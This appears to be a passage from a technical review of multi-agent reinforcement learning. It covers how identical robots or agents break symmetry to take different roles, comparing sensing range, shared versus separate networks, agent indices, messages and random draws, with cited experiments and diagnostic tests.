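$$\tfrac12+\int_0^{1/2}\left(2p_tq_t-p_t^2-q_t^2\right)dt=\tfrac12-\int_0^{1/2}(p_t-q_t)^2\,dt\;\le\;\tfrac12.$$

Without sensing, therefore, no shared policy does better than going to the midpoint, even one that uses the starting positions. Agents that can sense each other in time can each take a different goal and approach a reward of 1.

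Amir and colleagues tested this by giving the agents a range sensor, which measures how close other agents are within a certain radius. They raised the radius from 0 to 0.35 and used four random seeds. The gain from separate networks shrank as the radius grew, because agents that shared a network could sense each other and head for different goals.

The experiment supports the claim that letting agents sense one another can replace giving them separate networks, since the sensor was changed. It covers only one reward, with two agents and two goals, and Amir and colleagues used few seeds because they regarded the effect as already established. It measures the difference between a team with a shared network and a team with separate networks, which can shrink if the shared team improves or if the separate team gets worse. A designer can infer little from a radius of 0.35 in this arena about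 the range another task needs.

### Which patterns identical robots can form

Robots that see each other may still have identical observations. This happens if the two robots on the line are again equally far from its midpoint but have no common left and right, so each takes the direction of the other as "forward". Each sees the other robot and one site ahead and the other site behind, and the distances are the same for both. A deterministic shared policy therefore gives them the same instruction, and "go forward" and "go back" each send them to different sites. They split up whichever site the policy picks, and can meet only halfway between A and B. Blind robots with common names for the sites, by contrast, could meet easily but found it hard to split up.

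*Distributed Anonymous Mobile Robots* (Suzuki and Yamashita, 1999) gives a general theory of such cases. Its robots are points on a plane that look alike and run the same deterministic algorithm. Each one wakes at unpredictable moments, observes the positions of all the others and moves. The robots agree on which way is anticlockwise, but each has its own origin, unit of length and direction of the $x$-axis.

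Whether the robots can form a given pattern depends on how many of them have the same *view*, meaning that the positions of the others, and the way the others' coordinate systems lie, look the same to each of them in its own coordinates. Let $m$ be the size of the largest group with the same view. If $m\ge 2$, Suzuki and Yamashita prove that the $n$ robots divide into groups of $m$, that each group stands at the corners of a regular polygon, and that all these polygons have the same centre. (Two robots count as a polygon with two corners.)

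If all the robots wake at the same moments, this arrangement persists. Robots with the same view compute the same move in their own coordinates, so the group may rotate or change size but remains a regular polygon around the same centre. Its members still have equal histories, so the same argument applies at the next step. This leads to the result that the robots can form a pattern of $n$ points, at some size and rotation, if and only if $m=1$ or the pattern divides into $n/m$ regular $m$-sided polygons with one common centre.

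Suppose four robots stand in a square and each robot's $x$-axis points at the next robot. All four have the same view, so they can form only a square or gather at a point. If their $x$-axes all point east instead, each robot has a different view and they can form any pattern. A shared compass is therefore enough to let identical robots take different roles. The only patterns the robots can form from every starting configuration are a single point and a regular polygon.

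When the views differ, the robots need a way to use that. At first a robot sees only positions, not the others' coordinate systems, so each robot moves along its own axes while the others watch. Once all of them know all the views, they rank the views by a fixed rule, and the robot with the third-ranked view takes the third point of the pattern. (A later note, Suzuki and Yamashita's *Erratum* (2006), corrects a detail of how the robots signal and leaves the main results standing.)

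This method relies on memory, and memory can matter even when robots only have to meet. Two robots that each walk to the midpoint between them meet if they always move at the same time, but if only one wakes at a time, they get closer forever without meeting. Suzuki and Yamashita prove that no memoryless algorithm guarantees that two robots will meet, and give an algorithm with memory that does. All these results are for deterministic algorithms; if each robot took one small random step, they would almost certainly break the symmetry of the square.

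### When robots can see only so far

Hahn, Harbig and Kling (2024), in *Forming Large Patterns with Local Robots in the OBLOT Model*, state the condition using *symmetricity*, the largest $m$ for which a set of points divides into regular $m$-sided polygons with the same centre. A swarm can form a pattern only if the symmetricity of its starting positions divides that of the pattern. For instance, robots that start as a regular polygon can't form an arrow. Adding a robot at the centre lowers the symmetricity to 1, because that robot can act as a leader.

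If the robots can see the entire swarm, this condition is also sufficient, even for robots without memory. *Pattern Formation by Mobile Robots with Limited Visibility* (Yamauchi and Yamashita, 2013) proves that memoryless robots with limited range sometimes can't form a pattern that satisfies the condition. With memory, they can form every pattern that robots with unlimited sight can. According to Hahn and colleagues, such robots first move close enough together to see one another, using memory to avoid adding symmetry on the way, and then form a version of the pattern small enough to fit within their range.

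The impossibility proof assumes that something can stop a robot partway through a move. It is still unknown whether memoryless robots with limited range can form every permitted pattern when their moves always finish, but Hahn and colleagues settle part of the question. If the robots all start within sight of one another, they can form any connected pattern that satisfies the symmetry condition, at full size. Small clusters of robots travel along the pattern and leave one robot at each point. The robots in a cluster encode their progress in their relative positions, which take the place of memory.

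Whether a sensing range is long enough depends on how far apart the robots are when they have to settle their roles. If the range is too short, memory or an initial gathering can sometimes make up for it.

### Learning roles from observations

In these proofs, the designer writes the rule that turns observations into roles. A shared neural network has to learn such a rule. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) examined how well it does so in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*. They trained each team once with a shared network and once with a separate network for each robot. In both versions, the robots sent their observations to their neighbours.

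In one task, two robots of different mass push themselves along a line. The team's reward rises with the speed of the faster robot and falls with the energy spent, so the best plan is for the light robot to go as fast as it can and the heavy one to stay still. Neither robot observes its mass. The shared network made both robots push at first, which revealed the difference in mass because the light one gained speed faster. The network could then tell them apart by their velocities and stop the heavy one.

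In the corridor task, two physically identical robots start at opposite ends of a passage wide enough for only one, with two recesses in the middle, and each has to reach the other's end. Teams with separate networks and teams with a shared network both learned that one robot must give way. The separate networks needed about 20 training iterations (roughly 4,000 practice episodes), while the shared network needed about 300 (roughly 60,000 episodes).

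In the passage task, a rigid bar connects a large and a small robot, and they have to carry it through a wall with a large and a small gap. Each robot observes its velocity and the positions of the gaps and the goal, but nothing that depends on its size. The order of the robots and of the gaps varies at random, so robots sharing a policy could only guess which of them should take which gap. Wrong guesses lead to collisions, which the reward penalises. The team with separate networks learned to cross, but the team with a shared network never did. Robots with memory could perhaps have found out their sizes by testing a gap, but these had none.

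### What noise does to inferred roles

Bettini and colleagues then added random errors to the observations. In the two-mass task, the shared policy sometimes treated the heavy robot as the light one and made it move, while the separate policies were unaffected. In the corridor, the shared policy failed at very low noise levels. The separate policies also got worse but still finished about 20% of the time at high noise. Noise during training had a similar effect. In another version of the passage task, with one gap and an unevenly weighted bar, both teams succeeded without noise. At a noise level of 0.2, the separate networks succeeded more than 80% of the time and the shared network less than 40%.

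Real wheeled robots also ran the corridor task, ten times for each kind of team. In simulation, every run finished within 15 seconds. In the real corridor, the robots with a shared policy finished only 5 of 10 runs within 60 seconds, while those with separate policies did as well as in simulation. The shared-policy robots repeatedly swapped roles near the middle, each giving way and then advancing.

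This happens because the robots stand at mirror-image positions, so only their velocities can show who is going first, and velocity estimates on real robots are unreliable. The policy also had no memory, so it assigned the roles afresh at every step. Suppose each robot takes its own reading, which suggests the wrong role with probability $e$. The robots then disagree about their roles with probability $2e(1-e)$ at each step, and even when they agree, they may have swapped roles since the previous step. When they are nearly symmetric, $e$ is close to one half, so they in effect toss a coin at every step, as in the split task, but never settle on the result.

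The comparison covers only ten runs of one task. It also puts the shared policy at a disadvantage because that policy had no memory, and with memory it could have kept to a role once it had one. The separate networks avoid the problem only because training has fixed which robot gives way. If both robots ran copies of the network trained to give way, both would give way.

### Confirmation and repairs

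Later work has found the same weakness elsewhere. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robots in doorways, hallways and intersections, concludes that symmetric encounters can end in deadlock or oscillation unless something breaks the symmetry. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that self-driving cars from the same company have blocked each other at narrow intersections and in parking lots.

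Patil and colleagues tested whether agents can rely on the environment to make them differ. In their version of attention, a network component that weighs information from other agents, each agent draws a random number at every step, sees everyone's numbers and ignores teammates with lower ones. This random ranking made no difference in a foraging task, because food kept reappearing at random places, which gave the agents different observations. In a simulated battle, a team without the ranking won every game on its training map, with five units a side, but none on a larger map it hadn't trained on, with eight a side. A team with the ranking won 83% of games on the training map and 50% on the larger one.

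They conclude that differences from the environment are enough only when deployment resembles training. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one pair of maps, and a policy can fail on a new map for reasons unrelated to symmetry. They did test whether any randomness would help, and replacing the ranking with ordinary random dropout also gave 0% on the larger map.

Two repairs from 2026 give each robot an internal state that holds on to a decision. Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, describe robots that follow fixed paths and settle who goes first by changing speed, without messages or priorities. Robot $i$ has a decision value $z_i$, which makes it speed up when positive and slow down when negative, and an attention value $u_i$:

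$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\tanh(u_i h_i)-\rho_z z_i}{\tau_z},\qquad \frac{du_i}{dt}=\frac{u_0+\kappa_u z_i^2-\rho_u u_i}{\tau_u}.$$

The robot calculates $h_i$ from the positions and velocities it observes. It is positive if the robot would reach the contested stretch first and negative if the other would, and its magnitude grows as a collision becomes more likely. The terms with $\rho$ pull the decision $z_i$ and the attention $u_i$ back to rest, and the constants $\tau_z$ and $\tau_u$ set how fast they change. A robot that is slightly ahead speeds up and the other slows down, which widens the lead and increases the magnitude of $h_i$ for both. Attention rises with the size of the decision, so a decision also reinforces itself. Once a conflict becomes urgent, this feedback outweighs the pull back to rest, and the undecided state becomes unstable. When the conflict clears, $z_i$ returns to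 zero.

A tiny difference between the robots made the memoryless policy waver in the corridor, but here it settles the outcome once and the feedback maintains it. Sinhmar and colleagues prove that the robots avoid both collisions and deadlock if the sensing range, gains and actuators meet stated conditions, even with bounded sensing errors. They also tested the method on real robots. The method only changes the robots' speeds, so head-on encounters like the one in the corridor still require a new path.

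Qi and colleagues address that kind of encounter. Their running example is nearly the split task. Two robots start side by side and have to take different charging bays. Each robot keeps both acceptable outcomes open and uses a number to track how far it leans towards one of them, updating it as it watches the other robot. They prove conditions under which two robots running the same strategy settle on one outcome, and under which a robot can adapt to a partner that has already committed. The theory covers only two agents. Qi and colleagues also state that identical robots can never split in a single step, which is true only of deterministic strategies like the ones they consider.

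### When agents that see each other copy each other

In the examples so far, seeing one another helps agents differ, but it can also make them alike. In *Don't Believe Everything You Hear*, Salge and Polani (2014) simulated ten agents that search ten locations for a treasure. An agent visits one location per turn and learns whether the treasure is there. It may also see where the others go, but not what they find. Each agent keeps a probability for every location, goes to the most likely one, and treats every visit it sees as evidence about the treasure. Each turn, the treasure has a 1% chance of moving to a random location, so no agent can permanently rule out a location.

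| Share of others' visits that each agent sees | Share of visits that find the treasure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.18 |
| About 30% | About 0.32 |
| 50% or more | About 0.1 |

Random guessing scores 0.1, so agents that saw half or more of the visits did worse than agents that saw none. They visited the same location together and found the treasure only when it happened to move there. When the treasure stayed in one place and agents could permanently rule out empty locations, those with full visibility scored about 0.99 because they could copy each other's successes and abandon their mistakes.

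The failure occurs because the agents treat each visit as an independent clue, although most visitors are copying someone else. Suppose seeing one visit doubles the odds on a location. If eight agents copy the first one, the nine visits multiply the odds by $2^9=512$, although they contain only one agent's worth of evidence. An agent's own discovery that the location is empty can't outweigh that. Salge and Polani chose this simple update because an exact one would require each agent to remember all past interactions and model how those interactions depended on each other.

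This is consistent with the ordering result, that better observations can't lower a team's best return. The ordering compares the best policies, whereas Salge and Polani fixed the updating rule and changed only what it received. Agents that see every visit can ignore each one with probability 0.7, and they then behave exactly like agents that see 30% and score about 0.32. The best policy with full sight therefore scores at least that well. Salge and Polani recommend this random discarding. It is also stable, in that when the other nine agents saw 30% of visits, the tenth also did best at about 30%.

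An agent that can observe its teammates can base its actions on theirs. Its policy determines whether it does the same as they do or the opposite.

### Choosing a sensing range

A rough lower limit comes from how long the robots need to settle their roles. If two robots approach each other at speed $v$, the gap between them closes at $2v$. If they need $k$ rounds of observing and reacting, each round takes $\tau$ seconds, and they must not come closer than $d$, the range $R$ has to satisfy

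$$R\ \ge\ d+2vk\tau.$$

With the coin rule, seven rounds bring the chance of failure below 1%. If each robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, rounds last 0.2 seconds and the robots must stay at least 0.5 metres apart, they need a range of at least 1.9 metres. This ignores braking and delays, so the real minimum is higher. Sinhmar and colleagues derive a similar lower bound for their controller, and point out that robots with a longer range can start responding earlier.

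A designer can measure the effect of sensing range by training teams at ranges from zero to the width of the arena, with several seeds at each, once with a shared network and once with separate ones. Plotting the two returns separately is better than plotting only the gain, because the gain doesn't show which team's return changed. It also helps to plot how often the robots end up in the same role when they shouldn't, how long they take to separate, and how often they swap roles afterwards.

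The tests should include the sensor noise expected in deployment, since policies that perform equally well without noise can perform very differently with it. They should also include nearly symmetric starts, because robots get stuck in them and random sampling rarely produces them. The measure Chandra and colleagues offer for finding such starts is the angle between two robots' relative position and relative velocity, adjusted for the angle at which their paths cross. Values near zero mean the encounter is almost perfectly symmetric.

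| What the designer sees | Probable cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The shared team settles on a compromise, such as the midpoint, and separate networks do much better | The range is too short | Increase it until the shared team's curve levels off |
| The robots separate, but too late to avoid blocking each other | The range is too short for their speed | Increase it, or slow the robots down |
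| The robots take roles and then keep swapping them | Noisy readings and no memory | Add memory, or a rule that keeps a role once taken |
| The returns of both teams fall as the range grows | Training copes badly with the extra input | Train longer or change the network |
| The robots bunch together more as the range grows, and the return falls | The agents copy each other | Hide a random share of what they see of one another |

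A drop in performance at longer sensing ranges doesn't show that the extra information is harmful, because the designer can always run the policy trained at a shorter range and discard every reading from beyond that range.

A reasonable sensing range is the shortest one at which the shared team's curve levels off, with noise and symmetric starts included, plus a margin for faster encounters. Sometimes the shared team stays well below the separate one however far its members can see. The robots may be starting as exact copies with no randomness to separate them, or the difference that matters may not appear in any reading, as with the sizes of the two robots at the wall. A longer range won't help in either case, and the designer has to give the robots a difference in some other way, for example by adding an agent index to each one's observations.

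## Other ways to make identical agents act differently

The simplest way for a designer to make identical robots act differently is to give each one an index, which lets a shared policy send robot 1 to A and robot 2 to B even if neither can observe anything. The designer can also give the robots separate networks, or let them exchange messages or remember random draws. These options differ in what they require of the robots at run time, and some are much harder to train than others.

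### Numbering the agents

Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single network on the experience of all the agents and included each agent's index in its observation. They preferred this to training a separate network for each agent, because separate networks don't learn from other agents' experience and need more memory and computation as the number of agents grows.

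Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an index is enough in principle. Take any separate policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$, and tag each observation $\omega$ that agent $i$ receives with the number $i$. No two agents can now receive the same observation, so the single policy

$$\pi\big((\omega,i),a\big)=\pi_i(\omega,a)$$

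makes every agent act exactly as its separate policy would. Terry and colleagues describe this as a proof that the index allows convergence to optimal policies, but it proves only that an optimal single policy exists. Training may still fail to find it.

In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) found that sharing one network and giving each agent an index often fails when the team needs many roles. In their test game, each agent has a colour that it can't see and has to move to the landmark of that colour. Ten agents with separate networks learned this easily. With one network and an index, returns fell sharply with as few as three colours. They then widened the network in proportion to the number of colours, so that it had room for a policy per colour, but it still failed. They concluded that training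 on one agent's experience damages what the network has learned for the others.

One method groups the agents before training. A model learns a short code for each agent that helps predict the agent's next observation and reward, and agents with similar codes then share a network. The table shows average returns, where higher is better, so −180 is better than −221.

| Task | Separate networks | One network | One network with index | One network per group |
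|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 15 agents, 3 colours | −190 | −612 | −221 | −180 |
| Landmarks, 30 agents, 5 colours | −401 | −1,438 | −547 | −372 |
| The same, with a different sensor for each colour | −398 | −1,423 | −948 | −374 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots of 2 types | 0.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 32.3 |
| StarCraft battle, 10 units of 3 types | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

The bottom two rows show the disadvantage of separate networks. In the warehouse, a robot earns a reward only when it delivers the right shelf, which rarely happens by chance. A shared network learns from every robot's successes, while a separate network learns only from its own robot's. With 30 agents, separate networks also took about twice as long per training step as grouped ones, and with 200 agents Christianos and colleagues could not run them at all.

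The agents in these tests differ in ability or reward, so they are not identical. The grouping method would put two identical robots in the same group. Christianos and colleagues leave the case of identical agents with different roles to future work.

### What goes wrong when a network learns from an index

*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tests identical agents in two games. In the specialisation game, each of $n$ agents picks one of $n$ actions and earns $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of agents that picked that action. The average reward is therefore the number of different actions picked, divided by $n$. In the synchronisation game, agents earn 1 if they all pick the same action and less the more they disagree. Each game lasts ten rounds, and the agents see everyone's previous choices. For comparison, agents that choose at random score $1-(1-1/n)^n$ on average in the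 specialisation game.

| Game | Agents | Random choice | Separate networks | One network | One network with index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 2 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Specialisation | 4 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Specialisation | 16 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Synchronisation | 2 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Synchronisation | 4 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
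| Synchronisation | 16 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

With 16 agents, the team with an index picked only about two different actions, far fewer than it would have picked by chance. Separate networks with 16 agents scored the same as random choice in both games, so they had learned next to nothing in the 10,000 training steps, even though they seem to do much better than the index. In the specialisation game they clearly beat random choice only with two agents. The table is good evidence that the index works badly here, but it only weakly supports the claim that separate networks work well.

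The index also hurt the team in the synchronisation game. The agents could have ignored it, but they did not fully learn to.

Tessera and colleagues explain this by *gradient conflict*. Suppose both robots in the split task receive the same observation, but robot 1 should go to A and robot 2 to B. Robot 1's experience pushes the weights that process the observation towards A, and robot 2's pushes the same weights towards B. Tessera and colleagues measured the angle between the agents' updates and found that the updates often pointed in opposing directions. When they removed the observations and left only the index, the conflict almost disappeared, and teams of every size scored higher. This helps diagnose the problem, but removing observations isn't a practical solution because real tasks need them.

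Giving each agent an index helps more in small teams. In the StarCraft battles of *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it improved results for teams of five and eight marines. It did not improve them for a team of 27, and it slowed training.

To act differently at run time, the robots need only their index numbers, which are constants that sensor noise cannot corrupt. Bettini and colleagues call the difference an index produces only "apparent" heterogeneity, and group it with roles that robots infer from their observations. However, their noise experiments concerned inferred roles, and a shared network with an index should be less fragile because the index carries no noise. The index fails when two robots have the same number, or when a robot has a number that never occurred in training. Designers usually encode it as a list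 of $n$ entries, with a one in the agent's position and zeros elsewhere, so the network also accepts only one team size.

### Separate networks and incompatible optima

A robot with its own network can keep its role without sensing or hearing the other robots. A replacement robot has to load the network of the robot it replaces.

Separate networks still need a training method that can settle on one of several equally good plans. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows this with the XOR game, which is the split task with a single step. *Value decomposition*, a popular family of methods, learns a score for each agent's own actions and assumes that the best joint action combines each agent's highest-scoring action. In the split task, AB and BA are both best. For both to get the top score, A and B have to tie for each robot, but then AA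 also gets the top score, although it earns nothing. These methods therefore can't represent the task's rewards and may fail to learn it. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly, provably converge on the split task.

More roles make the right combination harder to find. If ten agents have to pick ten different actions, random choice succeeds about once in 2,800 attempts, so the agents almost never get a reward to learn from. In *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum* (2022), a standard policy-gradient method learned no useful strategy for this game, and neither did one that practised on randomly chosen easier versions. The paper's proposed method, which chooses the practice versions based on how training is going, did much better.

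### Sharing only part of the network

Many designs now lie between one network and one per agent. In Li, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, each type of agent uses a different region of one network, which adds no weights to train. Kaleidoscope, a 2024 method by Xinran Li, Ling Pan and Jun Zhang, learns which weights each agent should switch off and adds a term to the training objective that rewards differences. *Prism* (2026) factors each weight matrix as

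$$\mathbf W=\mathbf U\,\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf s)\,\mathbf V^{\top}$$

and learns a mask over the values in $\mathbf s$ for each agent. For a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, an agent's mask has 128 entries, compared with 16,384 weights for a separate layer.

HyperMARL, the method that Tessera and colleagues propose, uses a *hypernetwork*, a network whose output is the weights of another network. Each agent has a learned code $e_i$, and the hypernetwork $h_\psi$ turns it into the weights $\theta_i=h_\psi(e_i)$ of that agent's policy. The policy itself sees only the observations. The update to the hypernetwork is then

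$$\nabla_\psi J=\sum_i \nabla_\psi h_\psi(e_i)\;Z_i,$$

where $Z_i$ is the average update that agent $i$'s own experience calls for. Training averages out the noise in each agent's experience before it combines the agents. In an ordinary network with an index, every single experience changes weights that all the agents use.

Tessera and colleagues tested HyperMARL in 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents. When four agents each had to collect a different piece of food, it matched separate networks, while shared networks did worse even with as many weights as the hypernetwork. When Tessera's team also fed the observations into the hypernetwork, performance dropped, which supports their explanation. The method also learned tasks in which agents should behave alike. In a battle with 20 agents a side, it won 45% of games with its best settings, about the same as a shared network (42%). With longer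 agent codes and the same learning rate, it won between 9% and 35%.

A hypernetwork has more weights than separate networks when the team is small, but its size hardly grows as agents join. A new robot still needs a code, and because the codes come from training, the simplest solution is to give it an existing one.

### Setting the amount of difference

Designers can also fix how different the agents are. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write each agent's policy as a shared part plus its own deviation:

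$$\pi_i(o)=\pi_h(o)+\frac{D_{\text{target}}}{\hat D}\,\pi_{h,i}(o).$$

$\hat D$ is the current average distance between two agents' deviations for the same observation, and $D_{\text{target}}$ is the distance the designer wants. Suppose two robots each choose a point on a line, and their deviations are $+0.3$ and $-0.3$, so they are 0.6 apart. For a target of 1, the method multiplies both deviations by $1/0.6$, which gives $\pm0.5$. The shared part moves both robots equally, so it doesn't affect the distance. A target of zero gives an ordinary shared policy.

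This method, DiCo, leaves the reward unchanged and works with continuous actions, such as forces and speeds. The designer has to guess the right target or search for it by training repeatedly. Tessera and colleagues found good targets hard to identify for teams of more than two. The target also sets how much the agents differ on average over observations, so they can meet it by differing in situations where the difference is useless.

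In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024, since revised), Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok used DiCo to compare teams of physically identical players in simulated football. The teams trained against opponents with hand-written rules. A score of 1 means the learning team scored a goal in every match. With five players a side and no kicking, teams with a diversity target averaged about 1, and teams with a shared policy averaged 0.75. One player in the diverse team became a goalkeeper. When the players could also kick, teams with a diversity target again did best, while players in unconstrained teams became extremely different from one another and failed to learn the task.

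How much the agents differed also mattered. With two players a side and no kicking, a target difference of 0.2 worked best, and both 0.1 and 0.5 were worse. With kicking, the best target was 0.75.

Bettini and colleagues then played the best diverse five-player team against the best shared-policy team 10,000 times, and the diverse team won 50.6% of the matches. The advantage is modest, and its size depends on how many of the other matches were draws. The training results come from only three random seeds per setting, so the football study is better evidence that moderate diversity can help than of how much it helps.

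The same study compared DiCo with a shared network that used an index. Four agents started at a crossroads, with food at the end of four corridors of different lengths, and saw only their immediate surroundings. The network with an index learned to send agents into different corridors, but more slowly than teams with a high diversity target, and it ended with a lower reward. The target probably helped because it forced the agents to try different corridors before any had found the food.

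### When one network should make agents act alike

Agents that share a network can also interfere with one another when they should all do the same thing. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 900 agents on a grid to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent has its own reward, so this is not a Dec-POMDP.

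All the agents shared one network, which used the neighbours' last moves to estimate the value of cooperating and of defecting. To explore, they sometimes chose the action with the lower estimate during training. The more they explored, the less they cooperated after training, and the closer the difference between the two estimates came to zero. The result averages 30 random seeds for each setting, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

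Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to the shared network. Their evidence is that increasing exploration reduced cooperation less when they divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. But the grouped agents cooperated far less to begin with, so Weng and Lee set the threshold for collapse at 15% cooperation for them and 55% for the single network. Exploration also makes neighbours' moves less predictable, which would weaken the reason to cooperate even for agents with separate networks.

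The other experiment is more useful to a designer who wants to keep one network. It added two numbers to each agent's observation, the current exploration level and how far training had progressed. With both numbers, cooperation held steady as exploration increased, while either one alone helped only at some exploration levels. Without them, agents could not tell whether a neighbour defected because of its policy or because it was exploring, and the added numbers gave them some evidence.

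### Messages

Identical robots send identical messages, so a radio helps them split up only if they have something different to report, such as a serial number, a different sensor reading or a random draw. If they share serial numbers, the robot with the higher number can go to A and the other to B. Only the order of the numbers matters, so a team of any size can sort itself this way, and a replacement robot needs only a number that no other robot has.

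Lost messages do less damage than one might expect. Suppose each robot sends its number once and each message fails to arrive with probability $e$, independently of the other. If a robot that hears nothing goes to A, the team fails only when the lower-numbered robot misses its message, which happens with probability $e$. If the robot tosses a coin instead, the team fails with probability

$$\tfrac12\cdot 2e(1-e)+\tfrac12 e^2=e-\tfrac12e^2.$$

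At a loss rate of 10%, both rules succeed at least 90% of the time, and sending each number three times cuts the failure rate to about 0.1%. But if jamming blocks all the messages at once, both robots go to A every time under the first rule, while under the coin rule they still separate half the time. The designer should therefore plan for a complete outage when choosing what a robot does when it receives no message.

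Agents can also take turns, each choosing after it has seen the earlier agents' choices. The multi-agent transformer, which works this way, solved the split task every time in tests by Patil and colleagues. Choosing in turn takes longer as the team grows, and the agents need an agreed order, which in effect gives each agent an index.

### Random draws that agents remember

A robot can give itself a serial number by drawing a random number when it switches on and keeping it in memory. If ten robots each draw 32 random bits, at least two will get the same number about once in 95 million attempts. The robots need no factory labels, and a new robot can join by drawing its own number.

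If blind robots keep their numbers private, the numbers help them no more than private coin flips would. The robots have to exchange their numbers once, and after that they can keep their roles without a radio or a sensor.

The random ranking of Patil and colleagues uses new numbers at every step instead. In their tests, two agents split up every time, and so did three agents with three actions, while shared networks without the ranking did no better than chance. Because the network accepts any number of teammates, they could train four agents to spread out over landmarks and then run the same policy with two to eight agents, and it worked well at every size.

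The method has limits as the number of agents grows. Patil and colleagues trained two agents in a game with three actions and then added a third. The three agents never succeeded, although random choice would have succeeded 22% of the time. This was probably because the network had not been trained on the lowest of three ranks. Training also stopped converging at about five agents in this game, and with that many agents random choice earns a reward less than 4% of the time. The ranking lets the agents take different roles, but they still have to discover which combination of roles earns a reward.

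Drawing new numbers at every step also makes roles unstable, since two robots that redraw swap ranks half the time. This may not matter on the landmarks task, where an agent that has moved towards a landmark is now closest to it, so its position preserves its role. But in a narrow corridor, robots that keep swapping roles could block each other, as the wheeled robots with noisy sensors did. There it is better to draw once, exchange the numbers and keep the result until the encounter is over.

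### Matching the option to the team

Giving each agent its own index or network suits teams whose members and roles stay fixed. Messages and shared random draws suit teams whose membership changes, but they need a working communication channel when the agents settle their roles.

| What the team faces | What suits it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed team with few roles | One network with an agent index | Two robots with the same number |
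| Fixed team with many roles | Separate or partly separate networks | Slow learning when rewards are rare |
| Changing team size | Numbers that the robots exchange and rank | Ranks that never occurred in training |
| Members that fail and need replacing | Exchanged numbers, or an index that passes to the replacement | A replacement with the wrong number or network |
| Noisy sensors and no radio | An index or separate networks | Policies that infer roles from readings anyway |
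| Noisy sensors and a working radio | Random numbers that the robots exchange once and remember | Outages while the robots settle their roles |
| Roles that switch at known times | An index, with a clock in the observation | Clocks that drift apart |
| Roles that switch when something happens | A new exchange of numbers at each event | Exchanges so frequent that the robots keep swapping roles |

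## Measuring diversity and checking that observations are used

Agents with an index, agents with separate networks and agents that infer their roles from observations can all earn the full reward in the split task. They fail in different circumstances, but the return alone doesn't show which kind a training run has produced. The six tests below, run in order, help identify it.

| Test | Large drop or high value | Small drop or low value |
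|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the sensor that shows teammates | Seeing teammates helps with this task | The team can settle its behaviour in advance, or training fails to use the sensor |
| Retrain without memory | The current observation leaves out something useful | The current observation is enough, or training fails to use memory |
| Measure what the actions depend on | The agents react to what they observe | The agents follow a convention, or react in a way the measure misses |
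| Measure how much the policies differ | The policies differ | The policies are alike, though the agents may still take different roles |
| Add sensor noise | The policy relies on the sensor | The policy ignores the sensor or tolerates noise |
| Bring in partners from other training runs | The team relies on a private convention | The agents adapt, or all the runs reached the same convention |

The first two tests involve retraining. Switching off a trained team's sensor shows only whether that team uses it, and the return may drop simply because the network has never received a blank reading.

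### Taking observations away

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, for years the most popular benchmark for such teams, consists of 14 battles in which each agent controls one army unit and sees part of the field. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained teams whose agents observed only the time step and their own index, so each agent could only learn which action to take at each time step. On several maps these teams won as often as teams with the normal observations, and they failed to learn a good policy on only four.

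Timetables worked because the battles hardly varied. If the starting state and the transitions involve no chance, some fixed timetable of actions is always optimal. A policy that varies its actions from run to run earns the average return of the sequences it plays, which cannot be higher than the return of the best sequence.

Ellis and colleagues therefore built a new version with random unit types and starting positions, and timetable teams failed on every map. They also wanted to test *meaningful* partial observability, in which one agent observes something that matters for a teammate's action and that the teammate can neither observe nor infer. They compared a variant in which only the first unit to spot an enemy could ever see it with one in which every unit could see it once in range. Trained teams struggled in the first variant but came close to solving several battles in the second.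 The variants differ only in which units can see each enemy, so the gap shows how much the hidden information matters to these training methods.

A tester should run the blind test where random events can disrupt the plan. In the basic split task, the test would show that robots with separate policies gain nothing from sight, although sight helps them once a compass can fail.

### Taking memory away

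Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, ran the second test on 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks for multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). They trained each team once with a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, and once with a feed-forward network, which receives only the current observation. The *memory–reactive gap* is the difference in average return,

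$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}}=J(\pi_{\text{recurrent}})-J(\pi_{\text{feed-forward}}).$$

They used ten random seeds, paired the runs by seed and tested whether the gap was reliably positive. The gap passed this test in 16 of the 37 scenarios (43%). At their threshold, about two scenarios would pass by chance if memory never helped, so the benefit is real in most of the 16.

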